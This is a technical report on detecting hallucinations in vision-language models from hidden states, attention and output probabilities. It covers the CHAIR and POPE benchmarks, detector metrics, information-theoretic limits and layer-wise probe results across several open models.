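# Detecting hallucination in multimodal models from intermediate processing signals

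## What is a multimodal hallucination, and what can be read inside the model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and replies in text. It can caption a photograph, answer a question about a chart or transcribe a street sign. VLMs are the main kind of multimodal model, a broader class that also includes systems for video and sound. Like text-only language models, VLMs sometimes write fluent sentences that are wrong. Researchers call the error a hallucination when the image does not support what the model wrote. Some researchers try to detect these errors by reading the numbers that a model computes while producing its answer.

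A user shows a VLM a photograph of a living room with a lamp and an empty grey sofa, and asks for a description. The model writes: "A lamp stands next to a grey sofa with a dog on it." The lamp and the sofa are in the photograph, but the dog is not.

### How the dog gets into the caption

Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projection and a language model. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes this pipeline in symbols, which are useful because detectors differ mainly in which of the pipeline's vectors they read.

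The vision encoder divides the photograph into M patches and computes a feature vector for each, u₁ to u_M. Some patches cover the sofa's cushions, some the lamp, and some bare wall. In most designs, text has not yet affected the image features at this stage. InstructBLIP, an older VLM, is an exception because the user's instruction already affects them, as Chen, Yang and colleagues note in the Princeton study *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

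The projection, often a small network, maps each u to a vector v of the length that the language model uses for text. These v vectors are the image tokens. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or a piece of one.)

The language model then works on a single sequence: the image tokens, then the tokens of the user's question, then the tokens of the answer as they appear. The sequence passes through a stack of transformer layers, 32 of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that turns up in much of this research. After each layer the model holds one vector per position, the hidden state. A layer does not replace that vector but adds to it. Slightly simplified:

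state after the layer = state before it + attention update + feed-forward update

The feed-forward update works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, so inside the language model, the photograph can affect the word "dog" only through attention.

Each layer has several attention heads. A head compares the current position with the earlier ones and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, write the weights as

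softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

Here Q and K hold two learned projections of the hidden states ("queries" and "keys"), d is the length of the vectors, and M is a mask that is minus infinity for every later position, so those positions get zero weight. The head then sums vectors from the permitted positions, each multiplied by its weight. When the caption has reached "a grey sofa with a", one head might put 10% of its weight on the patches that show the sofa and most of the rest on the words "grey sofa".

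In this standard design, the image comes first in the sequence, so the image positions receive no information from the question or the caption. Kaduri and colleagues point out that the hidden states at the image and question positions therefore stay fixed once the model starts generating text.

The last-layer hidden state at the latest position is the final representation. The output layer converts it into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those numbers into probabilities, such as 0.35 for "dog", 0.2 for "cushion", and 0.15 for "blanket". The model picks "dog", adds it to the sequence, and runs the layers again for the next word. Researchers also apply the output layer to hidden states from earlier layers, a technique called the "logit lens".

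### Where a detector can read

| Signal | In the sofa example | When it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder features | The average of all patch vectors u | Before the caption starts |
| Hidden states at image positions | The vectors for the cushion patches after a middle layer | Before the caption starts |
| Hidden states at question positions | The vector at the last token of "Describe this image", which draws on image and text | Before the caption starts |
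| Hidden states at answer positions | The vector at "a", just before "dog", or at "dog" itself | While the model writes |
| Attention weights | The share of attention that goes from "dog" to the sofa's patches | As the model processes each token |
| Output distribution | The probability of "dog", or how widely the probabilities spread (their entropy) | When the model picks the word |

In the row on answer positions, the timing of detection depends on which word the detector reads. The model predicts "dog" from the hidden state at the preceding word, "a", so a detector that reads that state can flag the error before it is in the caption. The hidden state at "dog" exists only after the model has chosen the word and taken it back in as input, so a detector that reads there is one step late. A score from the last question position is available earlier than either, but it applies to the coming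 answer as a whole and cannot identify "dog" as the error.

The output distribution is an output signal because a detector can use it without access to the layers. Most of the other entries are intermediate signals, which the model computes before the final representation. The final representation falls between these two categories because it is inside the model, but only the output layer comes after it.

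The literature usually speaks of "black-box" and "white-box" methods instead, but defines them inconsistently. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines a black-box method as one that works from the text alone, often with the help of another model. The Princeton study by Chen and colleagues also counts token probabilities as black-box, which matches the meaning of "output signal" in this report. White-box access requires the model's weights, so nearly all the evidence on intermediate signals comes from open-weight models, mostly with about 2 to 13 billion parameters, and much less is known about the largest commercial systems.

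Detection also differs from mitigation. A detector assigns a score to the word "dog", while mitigation tries to keep the model from writing the word, through different training or a different way of picking tokens. Detection can support mitigation, since a system could respond to a high score by withholding the answer or passing the image to a stronger model. But a detector can be accurate and still not show how to prevent hallucinations. The Princeton group concentrates on detection because it considers complete mitigation unlikely.

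### Objects, attributes and relations

The dog is an object hallucination because the caption names an object that is absent. "A red sofa" would be an attribute hallucination, since the object is right but its colour is wrong. "A lamp stands on a grey sofa" would be a relation hallucination. The survey by Chen and colleagues groups relation hallucinations under the broader category of scene-level errors. It also separates all of these from contradictions of general knowledge, such as identifying the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids.

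Most detection work covers only objects, because people can usually agree on whether an object such as a dog is present. A method that detects hallucinated objects may not detect errors about colours or positions.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) proposed two main reasons why captioning models mention objects that aren't in the image. One is visual misclassification, as when a rumpled blanket yields features like those of a dog. The other is the language prior, the model's tendency to write what usually follows in text, whatever the image shows. In one example, a captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. A model that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone ranked "fork" first. A model that predicted objects from the image alone listed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table.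 The fork therefore probably came from the language prior.

Later work found the same tendency to invent familiar objects. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested four VLMs of that year on photographs from COCO, a large public collection with object labels. Between 42% and 55% of the objects the models invented were among the ten most common in the collection.

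### Two tests that supply the labels

To test a detector, researchers must first decide which mentions are hallucinations. They still rely on two fairly old tests, CHAIR and POPE, for much of this labeling.

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) comes from the 2018 paper by Rohrbach and colleagues. It covers the 80 kinds of object that COCO's annotators outlined in the photographs. A program splits a caption into words, makes them singular and maps synonyms to the 80 names, so that "player" counts as "person" and "sofa" as "couch". A special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then compares the result with a list of what is really in the picture, which it compiles from the outlines and from captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Neither source is enough. The annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also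 call tables, and human captions leave out a good deal of what is visible. The two scores are:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

In the sofa caption, CHAIR counts two objects, "sofa" and "dog". It does not count the lamp, which is not one of the 80 kinds of object it covers. One of the two counted objects is hallucinated, so CHAIR_i is 1/2 and the caption counts as hallucinated for CHAIR_s.

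Studies that compare models report these averages, but detection studies need a label for each mention of an object. *MetaToken* (2024), for instance, uses CHAIR to label every object in a caption 0 if it is in the image and 1 if it is not. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

CHAIR matches strings and ignores context, and the Princeton study lists what goes wrong:

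- "Orange" the colour counts as the fruit. This happened so often with two of the six main models that the researchers dropped the word from their main results. (Their conclusions held with or without it.)
- If a caption of an empty park remarks that people would enjoy it on a sunny afternoon, "people" counts as a hallucination.
- So does "cat" in a caption that quotes the writing on a shirt.
- In the other direction, if the photograph shows one person and the caption describes two, CHAIR finds nothing wrong.

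COCO's labels are also incomplete: Kaduri and colleagues show a photograph whose annotations omit a clearly visible pair of glasses. The scores depend on the wording of the prompt as well. When Li and colleagues changed "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the share of LLaVA's captions containing a hallucination rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. The captions also became longer, which left more room for mistakes.

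That instability led Li and colleagues to design POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces the caption with yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The usual version takes 500 COCO photographs and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. There are three sets of absent objects: random objects, the most common objects in the collection, and "adversarial" objects, which often appear alongside what is in the picture. For an empty sofa, the adversarial questions are the hard ones because they are about things that living rooms usually contain.

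POPE is simple to score, and its even split between "yes" and "no" answers exposes models that agree with everything. One 2023 model, mPLUG-Owl, answered "yes" to 96% of the questions in the random set and got 53% right. But POPE tests a narrower ability than captioning does. A model may correctly answer "no" when asked whether an image contains a dog, and still mention a dog when describing the same image.

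POPE also inherits COCO's mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled all 500 images by hand. Among the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% for "no". Relabelling moved InternVL2.5-26B from first place to tenth on the main score. Many models scored above 90% on both kinds of question with either set of labels, so POPE has little room left to separate good models. Researchers still use it, and Kogilathota and colleagues drew 1,230 of their 10,000 test items from it.

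### How to score a detector

A detector scores each object mention, with higher scores for mentions more likely to be hallucinated. Two measures summarise how well these scores separate hallucinated mentions from correct ones. An example with ten mentions illustrates both measures.

AUROC is the probability that a random hallucination scores higher than a random correct mention. Suppose two of ten mentions are hallucinations, and they have the highest and fourth-highest scores. The first scores higher than all eight correct mentions and the second scores higher than six, so hallucinations score higher in 14 of the 2 × 8 = 16 pairs, and AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means that hallucinations tend to score lower than correct mentions.

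AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how many false alarms come with the hits. It is usually calculated by averaging the precision at each hallucination in the list, where precision is the share of mentions flagged so far that are hallucinations. At first place, one of one flagged mention is a hallucination, so precision is 1. At fourth place, two of four are, so precision is 0.5. The average gives an AUPRC of 0.75. Chance level is the share of hallucinations in the data, here 0.2.

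AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely when hallucinations are rare. If the same two hallucinations are placed among 80 correct mentions, and 20 of those rank above the lower-ranked hallucination, AUROC is still 0.875. But precision at that hallucination is only 2/22, and AUPRC falls to about 0.55. An AUPRC therefore means little without the hallucination rate. In the Princeton tests, that rate ranged from 15% to 26% of object mentions, depending on the model. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a detector that used only the probability of the word reached an AUROC of 0.72 and an AUPRC of 0.45, compared with a chance AUPRC of 0.23. Anyone who deploys a detector must also choose the score at which it flags a mention, which neither measure determines.

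### Why look inside at all

Another system can check the caption. FaithScore, one of the methods in the survey by Chen and colleagues, uses a GPT model to break an answer into small factual claims and a second model to compare each claim with the image. Other methods generate several answers and measure how much they disagree. These approaches work with closed models, but they require extra computation and most need a finished answer.

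By contrast, a model computes its hidden states and attention weights in an ordinary forward pass (a single run of the input through the layers), and no outside judge has to look at the picture. Kogilathota and colleagues took this furthest by scoring the risk of hallucination before the model had written anything. They used probes, small classifiers trained on the model's vectors while the model itself stayed fixed. Running 10,000 items through eight VLMs and training every probe took about ten hours on one graphics card. They needed a judge only for the training labels, which another language model produced by comparing the VLMs' answers with reference answers.

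The Princeton study raises the concern that the detector may be relying on the same signals that produced the error. If the encoder represents a rumpled blanket as something dog-like, every later layer starts from that mistake, and the states at "dog" may look much as they would with a real dog on the sofa. Detection is more promising when the hallucination comes from the language prior, because the image features may still be those of an empty sofa. Even then, the detector could score well without picking up the conflict between the word and the image features, since hallucinations tend to come late in a caption and a word's position alone can help predict them.

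## Can an earlier step carry more information than the final representation?

Detectors that read a middle layer often beat detectors that read the last one. In text-only language models, Wang, Cao and colleagues consistently found the best layer somewhere in the middle (*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, 2026). Whether the middle of a model can contain more information about an error than the end depends on which vectors we compare and what we mean by information.

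### What processing cannot add

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about a label Y is its entropy, H(Y), which is one bit for a fair coin toss. The mutual information between a signal X and the label is the uncertainty that X removes:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen X. Let Y be whether there is a dog in the photograph, and suppose that a program computes T from X without any other source of information about the dog. Then the data processing inequality holds:

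I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing can preserve or lose information about the dog, but cannot add any. Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, applies the rule to neural networks, where no later layer can add information about the label that is missing from the input.

In a VLM, layer 11 computes its hidden states from the hidden states at all positions after layer 10 and from its own weights, which are the same for every photograph. The hidden states at all positions after layer 11 therefore cannot hold more information about the photograph than those after layer 10. The same is true of every later step, so a complete earlier layer always holds at least as much information about the photograph as the final representation. This result is not very useful, though, because by the same argument the raw pixels hold at least as much as any layer.

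Detectors rarely read a complete layer. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA turns an image into 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and a typical probe reads a single vector. Information about the image can increase from one layer to the next at a single position, because attention brings it in from other positions. Before the first layer, the vector for the last word of "a grey sofa with a" is the same whether or not there is a dog on the sofa. By the last layer, that position has drawn on the image tokens, so its vector can hold far more information about the dog. Either a middle layer or the last one could hold more information about the image at that position, because attention may still be adding it while other updates, which prepare the next word, degrade what was already there.

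The model computes attention weights from hidden states, so the weights add no information to the full set of those states. They may still contain information that the final vector lacks, because different weights can give the same weighted sum of vectors. If two cushion patches have nearly identical vectors, moving weight from one patch to the other hardly changes the sum, and the final vector may not show which patch received the weight.

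### A toy case: evidence or prior

Suppose that a model names an object if visual evidence supports it or if the language prior does. E is 1 when there is visual evidence and P is 1 when the prior favours the word:

named = E or P

Out of every 100 mentions, 20 lack visual evidence, so the prior alone produced them. These are the hallucinations. For someone who knows only this rate, the uncertainty about a random mention is

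H(Y) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits

The one-bit output "named" has the same value for all 100 mentions, so it gives no information about which ones are hallucinations. The evidence bit E, from an intermediate step, removes all 0.72 bits of uncertainty, because a mention is a hallucination exactly when E is 0. The output loses this information because the "or" produces the same value for either reason for naming an object.

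The gap narrows if the output includes a probability as well as a word. Suppose the prior also favours half of the 80 correct mentions, and the model gives a word a higher probability when evidence and prior agree. The model then gives 40 mentions high confidence, all of them correct, and 60 mentions lower confidence, 20 of them wrong. The remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.92, or about 0.55 bits, so the probability carries about 0.17 bits. As a detector, it would have an AUROC of 0.75, counting ties as half, compared with 1 for the evidence bit and 0.5 for chance.

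A more serious limit of the example is that a real final representation is a vector with thousands of dimensions, so the evidence bit may survive in one of them, or in some combination, even when the model picks the same word for either value of the bit. The example shows that a step can destroy the information, but it gives no reason to think that steps in real models do.

For text, there is a strong argument that an earlier step cannot carry more information about the prompt than the final representation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors. They take any two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. The components of a standard transformer are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so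 this distance is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set that a random initialisation has probability zero of landing in. The first case is ruled out by a single setting that gives the two prompts different final vectors, such as one where an attention head copies the first token at which they differ. The paper also proves that ordinary training by gradient descent does not move the weights into the probability-zero set.

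Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in practice by comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found no two that coincided at any layer of any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors rose from 0.001 after the first layer to 0.62 after the last.

If the final vector identifies the prompt, it contains all the information about any label that the prompt determines, so no earlier step can contain more. The question remains open for images. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models to future work, and some VLMs merge image patches before passing them to the language model, which could destroy detail.

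Even for text, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovering the prompt as a problem with one correct answer that is hard to compute. The exact method of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the states at every position of a layer. It tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the resulting state matches, and it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly in GPT-2 Small. They have no efficient method that works from the final vector alone.

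Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, tried the harder task of reconstructing a text from a single last-token vector. Their trained decoder recovered about half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages. It usually got the subject right but often got details wrong. For example, it reconstructed a passage about 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards as one about 14 films and the 80th Academy Awards. Recovery was best around layers 10 to 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, but near the last layer in Gemma-7B. The collision tests suggest that the vectors at all these layers identify the text, so Llama's middle layers probably held no more information about it than the last layer, but held it in a form that was easier to decode.

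### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. They begin with a family V of permitted prediction rules, such as all linear probes. Each rule f takes an input x and gives a probability for every possible value of the label. It can also make a prediction without any input, written ∅. The uncertainty for this family is the lowest average loss that any of its rules can reach:

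H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

H_V(Y | ∅) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](y)

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since the best rule may only be approachable.) Usable information, which Xu and colleagues call predictive V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is how much the best linear probe reduces the average loss compared with a constant guess. With a hallucination rate of 20%, the best constant guess has an average loss of 0.72 bits. If the best linear probe on some layer reduces the loss to 0.50 bits, that layer has 0.22 bits of usable information for linear probes.

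Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions contain the same total information. But a program that classifies ordinary text can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted.

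A small example shows how a network layer could do the same. Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and that visual evidence is present when their product is +1. All four combinations are equally common. The two coordinates together determine the label, so the total information is one bit. But no straight line separates the two cases, and the best linear probe does no better than a constant guess. If the next layer computes the product and stores it in a separate coordinate, usable information rises from zero to one bit. If a later layer multiplies that coordinate by an unrelated sign and stores the sign elsewhere, usable information falls back to zero, although the total has remained one bit throughout. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a vector can have high total but low usable information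 when it encodes the label very nonlinearly.

Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says it does not, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is only about wording, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and usable information does not obey it.

Usable information is also much easier to measure. Mutual information between continuous variables can be infinite and is hard to estimate from data, as Armano notes, so researchers often sort the values into bins first. To estimate usable information, they can train a probe and measure its loss on new examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks as the amount of data grows, if the family of rules is not too flexible.

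Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, applied the idea of usable information to each layer of text-only models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to measure how much more predictable a question became when the model had also read the accompanying passage. This gain rose and fell with depth. Summed over all layers, it identified unanswerable questions with 75% accuracy on one dataset, compared with 52% for a probe on the last layer. On another dataset, the accuracies were 56% and 55%. Their measure departs from Xu and colleagues' definition of usable information because it relies on the model's fixed output layer, which may suit early layers poorly. Many of their values are negative, which is impossible under that definition.

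The projection from a VLM's vision encoder to its language model offers a cleaner comparison. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of 200 bird species and measured how often the five photographs most similar to a given one included another of the same species, comparing image vectors from before and after projection. After projection, this share fell from 21.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% in Idefics2, but rose from 11.7% to 26.4% in Qwen2.5-VL.

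The projection receives the image only through the encoder, so the rise in Qwen2.5-VL must come from arranging existing information more conveniently. The fall in LLaVA need not mean a loss of information, despite the study's title. LLaVA's projection keeps all 576 patches and lengthens each vector from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, so it doesn't have to discard anything. A real loss is more plausible in Idefics2, which compresses the 576 patches into 64 vectors.

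### Colours that fade and return

Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, traced information about an object's canonical colour through several VLMs. Canonical colour is the colour an object typically has, such as yellow for a banana. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, up to five of each, converted them to greyscale and evened out the brightness. They then trained linear probes on the average of the patch vectors to choose the object's canonical colour from ten options. They tested the probes on kinds of object absent from the training data, so the probes could not succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow.

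 Always guessing white, the most common colour, would be right 14% of the time. On five vision encoders, the probes reached 40% to 44%.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the greyscale images still revealed the original colours. They converted images of wrongly coloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to greyscale. The probes could not recover the false colour, but they still predicted the canonical one better than chance. A greyscale image of a banana still contains information about the banana's canonical colour, because the shape identifies the object and the object determines the colour. The model's weights link bananas to yellow. Since the weights are the same for every image, this link counts as processing and adds no information to the total.

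The researchers then compared the original vision encoder, the same encoder after VLM training, and the image positions inside the language model. A second set of probes had to identify the object itself. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for each.

| Model | Label | Original encoder | Encoder after VLM training | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | Colour | 43.9% | 36.8% | 42.7% |
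| Molmo | Object | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Colour | 43.0% | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Object | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| PaliGemma | Colour | 43.3% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| PaliGemma | Object | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

In mPLUG-Owl, the linear probes could barely identify objects from the retrained encoder but identified most of them from the language model. Most of the recovery happened in the module that connects the two. That module receives the image only through the encoder, so the encoder must have held the information even though the probes missed it. With blank images, accuracy stayed near that of a constant guess, which suggests that the recovered signal came from the photographs.

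Chen and colleagues describe the pattern as "reformatting rather than removal", and note that a nonlinear probe might have found more in the encoder. Averaging may also have contributed, because the probes received only the mean of the patch vectors, while the connecting module could read each patch separately. mPLUG-Owl's language model cannot have more information about the image than the encoder that supplied it, so the higher probe accuracy in the language model shows that probe accuracy does not measure total information. PaliGemma hardly shows the effect, so it depends on the model and perhaps on how its developers trained it.

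### Three meanings of "exceeds"

The claim that an intermediate signal exceeds the final representation may mean that the signal contains more total information about hallucination. By the data processing inequality, a complete earlier layer contains at least as much. Showing that it contains strictly more requires inputs with different labels, such as a sofa with a dog and a sofa without one, that lead to the same final vector but different earlier states. A probe that fails on the final vector is not enough, because the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot read. The claim is easier to disprove, because if any decoder, however complicated, can reconstruct the earlier signal from the final vector, then the final vector has lost none of that signal's information.

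The researcher may instead mean that detectors can extract the information more easily from the earlier signal. Most of the evidence from probes concerns this claim. To test it fairly, researchers need to train the same kind of probe on both signals, with the same examples and the same amount of tuning, and compare the probes' losses on new images. They also need to choose the earlier layer on separate data, because choosing it on the test images would give the earlier layers of a 32-layer model 31 chances at a lucky score, compared with one for the last layer.

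For someone building a detector, it matters just as much whether the earlier signal improves on the final vector when a probe can read both. Conditional usable information, which both *Data Checklist* and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* describe, measures this:

H_V(Y | final) − H_V(Y | final, earlier)

An earlier layer might detect hallucinations better than the final representation does, yet add little when the two are combined, if the final representation contains a noisier copy of the same signal. A signal that is weak on its own might still add a lot if it detects errors that the final representation misses.

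Finally, the claim may be that the model holds information that its output does not use. In the toy case, switching off the evidence bit removes a word that only the evidence supports, but makes no difference when the prior already favours the word. A probe reads the bit equally well in both situations, so its accuracy does not show whether the output depends on the bit. Researchers can test this with activation patching. They run the model on a photograph with a dog and on the same photograph without one, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and check whether the probability of "dog" changes. If a probe can read the dog's absence from that vector but copying it has no effect, the output does not depend on the information at that point.

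The colour study contains a possible case. When Chen and colleagues asked PaliGemma for the typical colour of the object in each greyscale image, it was right for 4% of the objects, while a probe on its internal states was right for 43%. But they did not alter those states to see whether the answers changed, and the model may have handled the question or the one-word answer format badly. Molmo's answers were right for 44.5% of the objects, slightly better than its probe.

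## Which layers and positions predict hallucination best?

Researchers usually study this question with probes. They often find that a layer past the middle predicts hallucination best, though it tends to be only slightly better than the last layer. The position the vector is taken from and the design of the probe can matter more than the choice of layer.

### How to build a probe

Suppose a team wants to use layer 20 of a VLM to predict whether the model's answer to a question about a photograph will be a hallucination. The team runs the model on several thousand questions and labels each answer 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, using object annotations or a second language model that compares the answer with a reference. For each question, it also stores one vector h, such as the layer-20 hidden state at the question's last token.

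The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which turns the vector into a probability of hallucination:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for hallucinations and low for correct answers. Many teams instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can also detect nonlinear patterns.

The team then tests the probe on questions held back from training, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights, one for each number in the hidden state, can usually fit 3,000 training examples perfectly, even with random labels. The held-back questions should also be about different photographs. POPE has six questions about each image, and a probe trained on five of them may just recognise the image when tested on the sixth.

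A high score on the held-back questions means that the vector contains usable information about the label, but that information may not be about the error itself. If a VLM makes more mistakes on counting questions, a probe that only recognises those questions will score above chance.

### Three positions and five depths

HALP (Kogilathota et al.) compared positions and layers in eight VLMs with 2.2 to 12 billion parameters, using 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. Most came from AMBER (3,926 questions about what an image shows) and HaloQuest (2,784 questions designed to mislead). The rest came from POPE, MME, HallusionBench (visual illusions) and MathVista (mathematical reasoning). About two thirds of the questions had yes/no answers.

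GPT-4 judged the answers and was told to be lenient, flagging only invented objects, contradictions and completely wrong answers. It flagged about one answer in ten as a hallucination. On a sample of 200 answers, it agreed with the consensus of three human annotators 97% of the time. If hallucinations were as rare in that sample, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed about 90% of the time, so the 97% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

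The researchers trained probes on three kinds of vector: the average of the encoder's patch features, the hidden state at the last image position, and the hidden state at the last question position. They took the hidden states from the first and last layers, and from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. They trained a separate MLP for each vector, using 80% of the questions.

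At the last layer, the question position gave an average AUROC of 0.87, while the image position gave only 0.69. The encoder features also gave 0.69. It makes sense that the two lower scores are similar, because in the standard design neither vector contains information from the question, so the probe has to predict from the image alone whether the model will answer correctly. Some of the gain at the question position may come from the question alone, so the gain doesn't measure the benefit of combining image and text. A probe on the same questions without their images would separate the two effects, but HALP does not include one.

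The table gives the AUROC at the last question position for each depth.

| Model | First layer | One quarter | Half | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.717 | 0.812 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.935 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.500 | 0.845 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.768 | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.935 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.862 | 0.830 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.896 |
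| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.931 | 0.903 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.504 | 0.897 | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.901 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.672 | 0.662 | 0.614 | 0.648 | 0.614 |
| Average | 0.718 | 0.832 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.873 |

The last layer was best only in Gemma3. The layer at three quarters of the depth beat it in the other seven models, but the average gain across all eight was just 0.016 AUROC. Except in FastVLM, no layer beat the last one by more than 0.03. These differences are small for a test set of 2,000 questions with roughly 200 hallucinations, where an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.015 by a standard approximation. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise because all the probes face the same questions, but the researchers used only one random seed. The results support a modest advantage for late-middle layers but give little evidence about which exact layer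 is best.

FastVLM is an exception in another way, because scores from its question position fell with depth and its best score, 0.709, came from the last image position, halfway through the model. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that models differ in where they connect visual information to the text, so the best place to detect hallucination differs too. They did not test this by altering a model, and one outlier among eight models is weak evidence for it.

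An AUROC above 0.9 still leaves many false alarms. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, the last-layer probe on Molmo caught 80% of the hallucinations, but only 54% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 57% and 49%. The researchers chose these thresholds using the test questions, so a deployed system would probably do slightly worse.

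### Does the probe recognise the error or the question?

Kogilathota and colleagues mixed the six benchmarks and split them at random, so the probe trained and tested on the same kinds of question. This could raise the probe's AUROC if hallucination rates differ between benchmarks. Suppose a model hallucinates on 20% of the questions in one benchmark and 2% in another of equal size. A probe that detects only the benchmark would give every question in the first the same high score and every question in the second the same low score. About 91% of the hallucinations come from the first benchmark, compared with 45% of the correct answers, so the probe's AUROC would be 0.73, counting ties as half, even though it could not distinguish any two answers within a benchmark.

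HALP's probes could be predicting hallucination partly from the type of question or image, since hallucination rates ranged from about 6% to 47% across eight subject areas. In Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2 and Phi4-VL, probes at the question position already scored 0.86 at the first layer, where image and question have hardly begun to mix. A probe at that depth seems more likely to detect the type of question than a conflict with the image. A probe on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder features scored 0.79 without access to the question, perhaps because a maths diagram looks different from a photograph.

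The results within subject areas suggest that the probes recognise more than question type. The last-layer question probes still averaged about 0.86 on questions about attributes, general image content, and text in images. Those areas also mix benchmarks and answer formats, so question type may still explain part of the score. The probes were weaker on questions about identity and general knowledge (0.69) and on questions about video frames (0.46). The video score is less certain because that area had only 170 questions, a fifth of which is about 34.

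The average was 0.88 for object errors, 0.80 for attribute errors and 0.71 for relation errors. A probe that works for nonexistent objects may therefore be much less reliable for relation errors, such as placing a lamp on the wrong side of a sofa.

A stricter test is to train the probe on one benchmark and test it on another. HALP does not include this test, but *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does, using the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B. *DRIFT* fixed the layer in advance and used four sets of questions that the model had to answer from memory: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions and the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. On datasets the probe was not trained on, most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when it read only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also read the answer.

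Some of the signal therefore transfers, at least in text. But three of the four datasets consist of short factual questions, and moving between those three is a smaller change than moving from household objects to geometry diagrams.

### Why might the middle be better?

Bhatnagar and colleagues also trained a separate detector at every layer. On WebQuestions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B rose to 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then gradually fell. It peaked around layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and around layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B, whose curve was uneven.

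They attribute the decline to a loss of information. A model has features that represent its confidence, but discards them in the last few layers because they aren't needed to choose the next word. Their experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because a detector's score also falls when the information is still present but in a form that is harder for the detector to use. They also expect their detector to miss errors that the model learned from false training data, since its hidden states may not signal uncertainty in those cases.

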